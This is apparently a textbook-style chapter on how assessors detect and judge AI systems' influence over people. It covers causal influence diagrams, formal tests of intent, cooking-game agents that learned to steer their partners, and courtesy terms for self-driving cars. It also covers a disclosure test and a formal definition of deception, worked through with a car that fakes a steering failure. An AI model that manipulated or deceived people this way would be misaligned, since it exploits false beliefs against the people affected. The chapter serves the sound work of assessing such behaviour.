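An assessor must know which influence to examine before applying any of these standards. This is easy in the merge example, because the table lists the driver's reply to each move. Most trained systems come with no such table, so the assessor has to work out how much of a system's high score around people comes from changing them.

### A definition in two conditions

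Sagheb and colleagues define influence by comparing two policies. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in light of everything that has happened so far. The robot starts with a policy $\pi_R^0$, around which the person behaves in some baseline way $\pi_H^0$. A new robot policy $\pi_R'$ is influential if

$$\mathbb{E}[R_R(\pi_R')] > \mathbb{E}[R_R(\pi_R^0)] \quad\text{and}\quad \pi_H' \neq \pi_H^0$$

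where $\pi_H'$ is how the person behaves around the new policy. In other words, the robot's expected score goes up and the person acts differently. Sagheb and colleagues also put it more bluntly: robots influence people when they "increase their own performance while manipulating the human's behavior". They don't mean this as an accusation. In their example, a car moves in front of a speeding driver to bring the driver down to a safe speed. The person has a reward function in their model, but it plays no part in the definition, so influence that helps the person and influence that hurts them count alike.

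If the car's starting policy is to wait, signalling, cutting in and faking a steering failure are all influential. If its starting policy is to cut in, signalling is not influential because it scores 4 instead of 6, even though the signal still gets drivers to make room. An assessor should therefore write down the starting policy, and doing nothing is usually the most informative one to choose.

The definition has two problems. First, a driver who brakes for cars that cut in and holds speed for cars that wait is following a single policy, so on a strict reading, a car that exploits this habit doesn't influence the driver. Comparing what the person actually does, rather than their policy, avoids this problem. Second, the definition doesn't require its two conditions to be connected. Suppose a car's new software finds gaps sooner, and drivers slow down a little to stare at its new roof sensors.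 The car's score rises and the drivers behave differently, but their staring doesn't contribute to the score.

### The path through the person

A *causal influence diagram* supplies the missing link. It has a decision node for the agent's choice, a utility node for its score, and further nodes for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. For the merge example the arrows are:

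- car's move → what the driver expects to happen if they hold speed
- driver's expectation → driver's reply
- driver's temperament → driver's reply
- driver's reply → car's score
- car's move → car's score
- car's move → driver's time
- driver's reply → driver's time

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that such a diagram allows what they call an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the score. When the variable describes a person, this is an influence incentive.

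In the merge diagram, the driver's expectation and reply both lie on such a path. The driver's temperament affects the score, but no arrow leads to it from the car's move, so the car can't change it within a single merge. The car's move does affect the driver's time, but no arrow leads from that time to the score. A planner that delays the driver by four seconds therefore has no incentive to cause the delay. The delay is a side effect, and an assessor who looks only for paths will miss it. A courtesy term in the score would add the missing arrow. The test would then detect an incentive to affect the driver's time, even though the designer wanted that incentive, because a path doesn't show whether an incentive is good or bad.

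The formal definition adds numbers. Let $X$ be the driver's reply and $U$ the car's score. $U_{X_d}$ is the score the car would get if it made its chosen move but the driver replied as they would have to some other move $d$. There is an incentive on $X$ if, under every best policy, some $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

The car's best move is the pretence, worth 7 seconds. If the driver had held speed, as they do for a waiting car, the pretence would have been worth -1 second. The 8-second difference comes entirely from the change in the driver's response.

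The test is more useful for ruling out an incentive than for establishing one. If the diagram is right and has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that *some* numbers would create one. For example, if this particular driver yielded to everybody, the incentive would disappear even though the arrows could stay the same. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is.

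Everitt and colleagues use the test to redesign a recommender system. The posts the system picks shift the user's opinions, which affect how often the user clicks. Because the system is scored on clicks, it has an incentive to change those opinions, perhaps by stirring up emotions that make clicking easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. The system is then still rewarded for choosing posts the user already likes, but not for changing the user. The fix fails if the prediction model has learned from users whom earlier posts had already changed, so they suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own.

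The method depends on drawing the diagram correctly, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what the nodes should be. People's beliefs and preferences don't have clear boundaries, and a system may not represent them separately. The right diagram also depends on the time span. A driver's temperament is fixed during one merge, but over a hundred merges the car's behaviour can make drivers more timid, so the diagram needs an arrow from the car's behaviour to the driver's temperament. Carroll and colleagues also warn against looking only at the objective. A language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text that contains it, and a diagram of the model's reward won't show that source.

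### Why an incentive isn't an intention

A system may have an influence incentive and never act on it, for instance because it learned another strategy in training that worked well enough. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case, in which a video-game agent was rewarded in training for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent had an incentive to get the coin but had learned to run right, so it carried on to the end of the level even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it.

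The obstacle planner shows the same gap in traffic. If it happens to drift towards the next lane, real drivers may brake, and its score may rise. A diagram of the real road would show a path from the car's movement through those drivers to the score. The planner can benefit from this influence without planning it, because its own forecast leaves out that path and predicts that the drivers will do the same thing whatever the car does.

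Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. To test this, they hold the outcome fixed at the value the action would have produced and check whether some alternative action becomes at least as good for the agent. If one does, the outcome was a reason for the action. Because an agent sometimes has several reasons, each sufficient alone, the definition fixes a set of outcomes together and requires the smallest set that passes this test.

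Suppose the car fakes the steering failure, and its gain depends only on the gap it gets. If the driver were going to drop back whatever the car did, the car could wait, take the gap and gain the same seven seconds, so it would have no reason to fake the failure. The car therefore intended the driver to drop back. It also intended the false belief, since a driver already convinced that a crash was coming would drop back even if the car waited. But it didn't intend the driver to lose three seconds, because if the driver lost them for some other reason and left no gap, the car would still gain nothing by waiting.

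The result depends on the alternatives in the comparison. Suppose the assessor compares the pretence with signalling instead, and records only whether the driver yields. Signalling to a driver who is certain to yield is worth 4, which is less than the pretence's 7, so the test no longer detects an intention to make the driver yield. If the assessor records the size of the gap, the test detects the intention again, because signalling with the larger gap guaranteed would also be worth 7. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way, and suggest that doing nothing is often a natural comparison.

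To decide which value of an outcome the agent intended, their definition then picks the best value the agent considered possible. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies, since the surgeon intended to affect survival but not to cause death. Ward and colleagues give the counterexample of a recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. If that is the best result for the recommender, the definition implies that it intended the viewing it couldn't affect and not the viewing it caused. Their own definition excludes outcomes that the agent doesn't believe it can influence.

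Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws its definitions from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, could foresee by its own estimate that the action might cause it, and aimed at it. The agent also intends any necessary steps towards that result. It *obliquely* intends a side effect if it regards the side effect as almost certain to follow from the action, or almost certain if the plan succeeds. Someone who plants a bomb on a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if the bomb probably won't go off. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's counterfactual approach, the bomber doesn't intend the deaths.

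Oblique intent covers the driver's lost seconds, which is useful for assessing harm, but it also covers the single second lost to the polite signal. Ashton's test for aims is even looser. When an aim isn't explicit, a result counts as one if some alternative would have been less likely to cause it. A car can nearly always wait, so taken literally, the test makes almost every foreseeable delay a *direct* intention. Ashton defends the clause as a fair description of how courts infer purpose from conduct, but concedes that a car designed to avoid such results above all else might never drive anywhere.

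For a planner like Sadigh's, an assessor can read most of what these tests need from the code, including the objective, the human model and the candidate moves. Language models and many other trained agents can't be read this way, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test. The assessor fixes the outcome in the agent's environment, so that it happens whatever the agent does, and checks whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting as it did. They prove that this test matches their belief-based definition when the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only if the change is strictly better. Real systems don't quite meet either condition.

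The researchers tried the idea on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model advised chewing the aspirin, so getting help to the user had been one of its aims. In another trial, they instructed the model to make a user say "banana". It kept hinting when the user suggested an apple, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted.

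| Test | What the assessor needs | Result for the pretence, compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Path test (Everitt and colleagues) | A correct causal diagram | Possible incentive on the driver's expectation and reply |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | The agent's probabilities and utilities, a set of alternatives, a choice of variables | Expectation and reply intended, lost time not |
| Direct intent (Ashton) | The alternatives, what the agent can observe, its own causal estimate, its aim | Expectation and reply intended; lost time too, on the loose reading |
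| Oblique intent (Ashton) | Some intended result, and the agent's estimate that the side effect was almost certain | Lost time intended |
| Behavioural test (Ward and colleagues) | A way to fix the outcome and watch the agent adapt | Drop-back intended if the car stops pretending once the gap is guaranteed |

### Influence learned from recordings of a cooking game

An agent can learn to influence people without anyone writing a human model for it. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) showed this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players share a kitchen, fill pots with onions or tomatoes, put the soup on plates and deliver it, earning 20 points for each delivery. The agent learned only from recordings of people playing with each other. This is *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent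 never practises with a person or a simulator.

For each of two kitchen layouts, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 ordinary games of 1,200 steps and five deliberately messier ones. In those five, one player earned a small bonus for moving ingredients onto counters, and the partner didn't know why they were doing it. The researchers then rescored all the games by the objective they wanted the agent to pursue.

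The method estimates the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, by passing later rewards back to earlier steps:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.99 per step. Suppose that in one recording somebody picks up a plate from a nearby counter and delivers soup ten steps later. Picking up the plate is worth about 18 points. If in another recording a player puts a plate on that counter five steps before anyone could pick it up, putting it there is worth about 17. No single game has to contain both the placing of the plate and the delivery. The method also lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the recordings, so that the agent doesn't act on untested estimates.

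The resulting agent put a plate near its human partner and went to fetch ingredients. In one game the partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues report that the recordings contained no effective influence of this kind.

They tested the agents with ten people, collecting 30 games of 400 steps for each layout and method. They used the standard game and two variants, one that doubled the reward when the human delivered the soup and one that doubled it for all-tomato soup. The offline agent outscored both an agent that imitated all the recordings and one that imitated only the ten best games. Its lead was larger in the variants, where the recorded players had not known about the bonus.

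A second set of experiments, with the same ten people and two new layouts, required the agent to respond to its partner's plans. Tomato soup again earned double, and only the agent had this information. Hong and colleagues gave this agent an extra component that compressed the last four states into eight numbers standing for the partner's *latent strategy*, the unobserved plan behind their choices. The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, and to move away once the partner headed for the tomatoes. It scored higher than an agent with the same history but no separate model of strategy, and both did much better than agents given only the present state.

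The blocking relied more on the data than the plates did. For these 20 recordings per layout, the researchers told one player about the tomato bonus and told the other that they were missing information, so that the recordings would include reasonably successful influence. The agent learned when to use this influence, which was already in the recordings.

A higher score doesn't prove that the agent influenced anyone, since the agent might just cook better. Hong and colleagues raise this question about the plates, and answer it with the game in which the partner dropped the onion. Their evidence for the blocking is also the scores and an example of play. A stronger check would pair each agent with a scripted partner that nobody could influence. An agent that cooked better would keep at least some of its lead, while one whose lead came entirely from influence would lose it.

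These systems were tiny by current standards. A three-layer network chose the actions, using 64 hand-picked features of the kitchen as input. Sagheb and colleagues treat methods of this kind as a special case of their own framework, which is the closest thing to a successor. They note that such methods can follow a partner's changing strategy but assume that the *way* it changes stays the same in the long run, an assumption that repeated driving trials call into question.

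### Testing with a partner who can't be influenced

A scripted partner of this kind can be the basis of a general procedure for finding influence:

1. Choose a starting policy and measure how much better the agent scores with responsive people.
2. Build a partner who behaves as people do around the starting policy, and keeps doing so whatever the agent does.
3. Run both policies with this partner. The part of the advantage that disappears is the part that came through the person.
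4. Restore the person's reactions one at a time to find which of them the agent depends on.
5. Let the agent learn that the partner won't respond, and see whether it stops trying.

The third step measures how much the score depends on influence, but an agent can benefit from people's reactions by luck, so only the fifth step gives evidence about intent.

In the merge example, the unresponsive driver always holds speed. With this driver, the pretence's advantage over waiting drops from 7 to -1, the polite signal's from 4 to -2, and the cut-in's from 6 to -50. The cut-in's result is a good reason to run the test in simulation. Because all three plans lose their advantage, the procedure flags coordination as well as manipulation. It would also flag one cook handing another a plate, since that plan relies on the second cook taking it.

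Restoring only some of a person's reactions reveals more. Ward and colleagues describe a hypothetical viewer who watches shows that match their tastes but can't be tempted by addictive ones. A recommender that serves people's tastes would do as well with this viewer as with anyone else, but one that relies on addiction would lose this viewer.

The hard part is building a partner who differs from a real person in only one respect. A scripted cook may also be slow, or stand where no recorded player stood, and the agent's score could fall for those reasons. Running the starting policy with the same partner helps, unless the more sophisticated agent is also more easily confused. A capable agent may also recognise the script and behave differently, which is a problem for full audits too.

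Telling an agent that an outcome is guaranteed can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to its intent. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it complied, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more likely refused because the extra sentence revealed what the text was about than because it had originally intended to teach the user bomb-making, as a naive application of the behavioural test would imply. An assessor can guard against this error by guaranteeing the same outcome in several different ways and checking that the agent responds consistently.

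A short trial can also miss slow influence. The cooking games with the agents lasted 400 steps. A companion chatbot that gradually makes its users less interested in their friends could pass a one-afternoon trial, because a user who can be changed and a user who can't would behave much the same on the first day.

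## Weighing whose objective the influence serves

Once an assessor has found an influence, one way to tell coordination from manipulation is to ask who gains. Influence can serve the agent's owner, the person influenced, both, or third parties such as the rest of the traffic. In the merge example, this test works well for catching the cut-in, but an assessor who relies on it could approve the pretence.

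### Charging the car for the driver's loss

Most planners serve the owner, because nobody else's interests appear in the objective. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observe that this caused little trouble while cars treated people as obstacles, since those cars stayed out of everyone's way. Planners that exploit drivers' reactions started cutting people off. Sun and colleagues' remedy is to add a courtesy term to the car's costs:

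$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda\, C_R^{\text{court}}, \qquad C_R^{\text{court}} = \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

The car looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. $C_R^{\text{self}}$ covers its own safety, speed, comfort and progress. $C_H$ is the driver's cost after responding to the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the baseline, the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation. The weight $\lambda$ is how much of its own cost the car will accept to spare the driver one unit. The total rises if the plan leaves the driver worse off than the baseline, but doesn't fall if it leaves them better off. Sun and colleagues defend this asymmetry with prospect theory, a psychological theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

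In their simulations, a selfish car merged into a small gap and made the human brake. With a higher $\lambda$ it left more room, and at the highest setting the human could keep their speed. When the human approached slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind them. At a junction, it waited for the oncoming driver to pass before turning left.

In the merge example, the baseline is a car that waits, which leaves the driver no worse off. Waiting then scores 0, signalling $4-\lambda$, cutting in $6-4\lambda$ and pretending $7-3\lambda$. If the designers have removed the option to pretend, the car cuts in when $\lambda$ is below 2/3, signals when it is between 2/3 and 4, and waits when it is above 4. If the car can pretend, it never cuts in, because pretending scores better at every $\lambda$. It pretends until $\lambda$ reaches 1.5, then starts to signal.

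At $\lambda = 1$ the car still fakes the failure, even though its objective weights the driver's time and its own equally. A designer who tuned $\lambda$ in a simulator where the car could only wait, signal or cut in would see a polite car at this setting, but it would start faking failures as soon as its planner found that manoeuvre.

Raising $\lambda$ to 2 fixes the problem here, but only because the pretence delays the driver by three seconds. If it delayed them by one second, the same as the signal, it would beat the signal at every $\lambda$. The courtesy term penalizes the size of a loss regardless of how the car caused it, so it can't rule out a deception that causes only a small loss.

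### What the driver would have had otherwise

Sun and colleagues try three baselines: a car that isn't on the road, a car that does everything it can to help the driver, and a car that carries on as it was. The choice often makes no difference, but it does when a human wants to turn right and the robot car is approaching from the left. Under the first two baselines, the human could turn at once, so the courteous car slows down and lets them go. Under the third, the human would have to slow down anyway, so the courteous car goes first and incurs no penalty.

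The baseline can affect which plan is chosen only when some plan leaves the driver at the baseline or better, because the penalty then stops at zero. If every plan leaves the driver worse off than the baseline, subtracting it lowers each plan's cost by the same amount and can't change the choice. A perfectly helpful car gives the driver the lowest possible cost, so with that baseline the courtesy term ranks plans exactly as a weighted sum of the two parties' costs would.

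Another weakness of the carry-on baseline is that it moves. Sun and colleagues' car replans every tenth of a second and compares each new plan with what it was doing a moment earlier, so an aggressive step can become part of the next baseline. Suppose the car in the merge example has already begun to signal and edge over. The driver will now lose a second if the car carries on, so that second no longer counts against the car's plan. The car then persists however large $\lambda$ is, whereas it would give up at $\lambda = 4$ if the baseline were an absent car. An assessor should ask for a baseline that the car can't shift by its own behaviour.

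### Do human drivers behave this way?

Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They took 153 lane changes on a Californian interstate, filmed from nearby buildings, and used 100 of them to learn two cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning, one with the courtesy term and one without. An extra term nearly always improves the fit to the training data, so the evidence comes from the other 53 lane changes. On those, the version with the courtesy term produced paths closer to the ones people drove and more realistic gaps for the driver behind.

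This is evidence of courtesy but not proof, since drivers who only want to avoid being hit from behind also leave room. The selfish version included a penalty for being close to other cars, which should account for some of that motive, but maybe not all of it, because the penalty depends only on distance and the risk also depends on how fast the other car is closing in.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't determine what $\lambda$ ought to be. Sun and colleagues concede that the weight is difficult to set, and that a model of how people drive may not be what we want a car to optimise. They suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than people, particularly when the cars have no passengers.

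### Weighing the other driver by an angle

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*. It describes how someone trades their own reward $r_1$ against another person's reward $r_2$ by a single angle $\varphi$:

$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, r_2$$

An egoistic agent, at 0°, ignores the other person's interests. A prosocial agent, at 45°, maximises the joint total, and an altruistic agent, at 90°, ignores its own interests. A competitive agent, at -45°, maximises its lead over the other person.

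Dividing the formula by $\cos\varphi$ shows that $\tan\varphi$ does the same job as $\lambda$. The difference is that this approach has no baseline and no cut-off at zero, so a car with a positive angle also gets credit for making the other driver better off. In the merge example every active move costs the driver something compared with waiting, so the two methods agree:

| Weight on the driver | Choice without the pretence | Choice with the pretence |
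|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ (0°, egoistic) | Cut in | Pretend |
| $\lambda = 1$ (45°, prosocial) | Signal | Pretend |
| $\lambda = 2$ (about 63°) | Signal | Signal |
| $\lambda = 5$ (about 79°) | Wait | Wait |

The prosocial car fakes the failure. This planner signals only if the designer sets the angle above about 56°, which means valuing the driver's time at one and a half times the car's own.

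Schwarting and colleagues mainly use the angle to predict other people. Their software tries candidate angles for a driver, predicts the path each would produce, and keeps the angle whose path best matches what the driver does. They tested this on 92 merges by human drivers. Compared with predicting each car on its own, modeling the merge as a game between purely selfish drivers reduced the prediction error by about 5%. Using the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the estimate as the driver moved reduced it by 25%.

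They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' findings despite the apparent contradiction, because a merging driver can give some weight to the driver behind and still give less than that driver gives in return. The recordings also came from different highways.

Better prediction can make a car less fair. In Schwarting and colleagues' example, a car waiting to turn left across traffic goes ahead if the oncoming driver seems prosocial and waits if they seem egoistic. If the car itself is egoistic, it will save time by delaying only considerate drivers. An assessor can check for this by comparing the time lost by drivers the car has classed as considerate with the time lost by everyone else.

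### When the total goes up

The simplest way to count both parties is to add their gains. The total is +4 seconds for the pretence, +3 for the signal and +2 for the cut-in, so the pretence ranks first if total welfare is the only test. Compared with the signal, the driver loses two more seconds under the pretence and the car gains three more.

A better rule is for the car to choose the move that gets it into the lane with the least burden on the driver, which here is the signal. A rule that nobody may lose anything would permit only waiting, because even the signal delays the driver by a second, and the car would be frozen again. The least-burden rule allows the car to impose some burden on the driver, but a larger burden isn't justified just because the car gains even more. The rule still can't exclude a deception that burdens the driver no more than the honest move does. The objection to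 the pretence is instead that it works only if the driver believes something false.

Courtesy can also benefit the owner. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* compared five courtesy strategies in simulated traffic and found that vehicles that cooperated could also benefit themselves, particularly when traffic was heavy. In moderate and heavy traffic, the strategy labelled egoism gave better mobility and fairness than altruism at the same level of courtesy, but worse safety, which a designer who reports only total travel time would miss.

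### Moving one driver for everybody's benefit

A car that is courteous to one person can inconvenience another. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, the robot car had to pass an obstacle by using the oncoming lane, where a human was approaching. With a high enough $\lambda$, it first backed up to block the car behind it, so that the human could get past undisturbed. The objective left out the blocked car's losses, which would have fallen on anyone inside it.

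Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, impose such costs on purpose, for the sake of the whole road. Autonomous cars can follow one another closely in a *platoon*, but they need a normal gap behind a human driver, and human drivers need a normal gap behind everyone. If the vehicles in a lane are in random order, the average space each one takes up is

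$$L + \alpha^2 \bar h + (1-\alpha^2)\,h$$

where $L$ is a car's length, $\alpha$ the share of autonomous cars, $\bar h$ the short gap and $h$ the normal one. The short gap occurs only when two autonomous cars happen to be adjacent, hence the square. If all the autonomous cars are together, $\alpha^2$ becomes $\alpha$. Lazar and colleagues' more realistic scenario has cars of length 4, short gaps of 11 and normal gaps of 30. With half the cars autonomous, sorting them reduces the average space from 29.25 to 24.5, so the lane holds about 19% more vehicles. The most that sorting can ever add with these lengths is about 20%. In a standard model of traffic, 20% more capacity halves the delay caused by congestion for the same number of cars.

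To sort the traffic, the autonomous cars first move into their assigned lanes. In lanes reserved for them, each one checks for a human driver behind it and slows down until that driver loses patience and moves to the right. The planner is the nested optimisation from Sadigh's work, with a term in the car's objective that rewards getting the human to change lanes.

The driver stuck behind the slowing car is delayed, and the objective has no term for that delay. Shorter queues may make up the lost time, but the capacity figure is a total across all lanes, so it doesn't show who gains. The benefit is also uncertain. Lazar and colleagues simulated 20 vehicles on a two-lane road, using optimising programs as the human drivers, and they stress that real people differ in ways that could have large effects. A real driver might tailgate a car that slows down for no visible reason.

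Sadigh describes another way to relieve congestion, which puts the burden on different people. Some autonomous cars take a longer route to free up the direct one, and a planner compensates their passengers, for instance with cheaper fares. In simulations, the average delay in the best outcome with these altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst outcome with selfish ones. The passengers accept the detour in exchange for compensation, while Lazar and colleagues' drivers don't know they are part of a scheme.

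People may be willing to carry some of the burden. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) surveyed a representative sample of Germans about how autonomous cars should distribute risk in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users, though they were volunteering in a survey, which is different from having a car assign them the risk.

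Suppose that, in the merge example, ten cars are queuing behind the merging car and each saves a second if that car gets in. This adds ten seconds to the joint totals for the signal, the cut-in and the pretence alike, so it is a good reason to stop waiting but not to prefer faking a failure to signalling. If anything, the effects on third parties favour the signal. The pretence leads on the joint total by only one second, and it loses that lead if the driver's alarmed braking costs the traffic behind them just over a second more than an ordinary slowdown would.

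### Assertive cars on public roads

Operators of driverless cars have also defended their cars' behavior as good for traffic as a whole. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, were once known for letting everyone else go first, but in 2025 the company acknowledged changing this. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that an assertive driver is more predictable and does what others on the road expect. In December another Waymo product director, Chris Ludwick, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Ludwick said the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco and that cars that are too passive disrupt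 traffic.

The company clearly gains, and so does traffic if Ludwick is right. Whether the person who has to give way gains is harder to say. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to Margines's point about predictability. In the study, 50 people drove through virtual-reality junctions and met a car that always yielded, never yielded, or responded to them in a way learned from human drivers. The responsive car caused less stress and hesitation than the other two. So drivers don't necessarily want a car that always yields, but the study doesn't show that they want one that pushes harder.

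"Assertive" also covers behaviours that burden other road users to very different degrees. Ludwick's example was crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, which need not inconvenience anyone if the other lane is clear. Bindley also describes a Waymo that avoided waiting its turn at a four-way stop by setting off at the same time as the car next to it, and another that began accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its front. Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking but said the software is designed to respect the rules of the road.

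Waymo reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That is a strong safety record, but the comparison is with humans, so it can't show whether assertive Waymos are safer than the deferential ones they replaced. It also doesn't measure the time other people lose. Judging whose objective the update serves would require Waymo to publish how often and how hard others braked for its cars before and after it.

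Tesla lets customers choose how assertively its driver-assistance system drives. In October 2025 it reintroduced a profile called "Mad Max". In release notes quoted in EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025), Tesla promises higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the "Hurry" profile. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reports that the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla for information and stated that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving. Schwarting and colleagues likewise suggest that a user could set their car's angle, which determines how it weighs others' outcomes against its own. The problem with such a control is that the person who benefits from a low weight on others' losses chooses the weight. A regulator could allow the control but set a minimum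 weight.

California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited repeated incursions into construction zones and an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that it was working with officials to resume service. It later recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The stated problems concern roadworks and police instructions, so they don't settle whether assertiveness towards other drivers was a mistake.

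### For the person's own good

Sagheb and colleagues describe a car that moves in front of a speeding driver to slow them down. This may well benefit the driver, though the driver would probably disagree. Influence that overrides what someone wants for the sake of their own welfare is *paternalism*, and it raises the question of who decides what is better for them.

The choice of objective changes what a courtesy term does. Suppose the designers of the merging car decide that dropping back makes the driver safer, and credit each yielding driver with a benefit worth three seconds. By this measure, the driver gains two seconds from the signal, loses one from the cut-in, and neither gains nor loses from the pretence. Since the courtesy term penalizes only losses, the pretence now carries no penalty, and the car chooses it however large $\lambda$ is. Social value orientation does better here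 because it also rewards the signal's two-second gain, and the car switches to signalling at the same 1.5 as before. Under either method, it is safer to measure the driver's losses by the driver's own objective. A designer who wants to add a benefit the driver never asked for should have to defend it separately.

A person's own objective isn't always a good guide either, because people make mistakes and lack information. Hong and colleagues say they built their cooking agent to steer "suboptimal" people towards better performance, and they attribute the suboptimality to cognitive biases or missing information. In the version where tomato soup earned double and only the agent knew, the partner who kept reaching for onions was playing sensibly by the scoring rules they knew, and their play was poor only because nobody had told them about the change.

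Blocking the onions was probably good for the partner if they wanted the highest team score, since they would have gone for the tomatoes themselves had they known that would raise it. If they cared about something else, such as practising onion soup, the agent served the researchers' objective and worked against the partner's. The scores rise in both cases, so they can't distinguish them, but asking the partner could.

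In the game, the agent could only move, stand still or handle objects, so it could not mention the bonus. A kitchen robot that can talk could not justify blocking its partner on those grounds, because it could say that tomato soup is worth double. A partner who wanted the higher score would then put down the onions voluntarily.

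## Testing whether the influence relies on a false belief

A courtesy term does not always rule out the faked steering failure, so an assessor also has to consider what the driver believes. The *disclosure test* checks whether an influence would still work if the person knew the agent's plan and its purpose.

### Predicting the response again

An assessor can run the test in four steps:

1. Write down the agent's plan, including what the agent will do if the person doesn't go along with it.
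2. Write down the purpose, meaning the response the agent wants and how that response raises its score.
3. Suppose the person knows both, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Predict the person's response again, and compare the agent's new score with the old one.

For a planner, let $b$ be what the person believes about the plan and its purpose, and $b^*$ the truth about them. The human model becomes $g(s, a_R, b)$, and the part of the agent's score that depends on the person being mistaken is

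$$R_R\big(s, a_R, g(s, a_R, b)\big) - R_R\big(s, a_R, g(s, a_R, b^*)\big)$$

In the merge example, this difference is zero for two of the car's three active moves:

| The car's move | Reply now | Reply if the driver knows the plan and purpose | Car's score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and edge over | Yields | Yields, losing 1 second rather than 2 | 4, 4 |
| Cut in | Yields | Yields, losing 4 seconds rather than 50 | 6, 6 |
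| Pretend to be out of control | Yields | Holds, losing nothing rather than 3 seconds | 7, -1 |

Of the three moves, only the pretence fails this test, whereas an unresponsive partner removed the advantage of all three. With the noisy driver model, the failure is not complete, because a driver who knows about the pretence still yields about 5% of the time.

The cut-in passes the disclosure test because it works by threat, and a threat works at least as well when the person understands it. Passing the test therefore doesn't by itself show that an influence is acceptable, because the car may still be coercing people.

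Even then, the cut-in passes the test only if holding speed would really lead to a crash. Suppose the car's software would abandon the cut-in at the last moment if the driver held speed, leaving the driver no worse off. A driver who knew this would hold speed, so the cut-in would fail the test. The emergency manoeuvre makes the car safer but turns the threat of a crash into a bluff. This is why the first step includes the agent's response to a refusal. A car that replans many times a second has no written policy for refusals, so the assessor has to simulate a driver who holds speed to find out how the car would respond.

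### A formal definition of deception

There is also a formal definition of deception for AI agents. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) adopts it from earlier work. An agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if

- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
- $T$ has a false belief about $\phi$, and
- $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

The definition refers only to behaviour, so it can be applied without looking inside the agent. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome was a reason for its choice, as in the earlier tests of intention. In the paper's example game, a defender, who may be weak or strong, wants to avoid an attack, and an attacker wants to attack only if the defender is weak. If the defender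 is weak but the attacker acts as though the defender were strong, the attacker has a false belief.

In the merge example, $\phi$ is the proposition that holding speed will end in a crash. The driver drops back as though $\phi$ were true, and would have held speed if they had seen that it was false. The car doesn't believe $\phi$, since it plans to return to its own lane if the driver holds speed. The car also intends the driver to drop back, so it is deceiving the driver.

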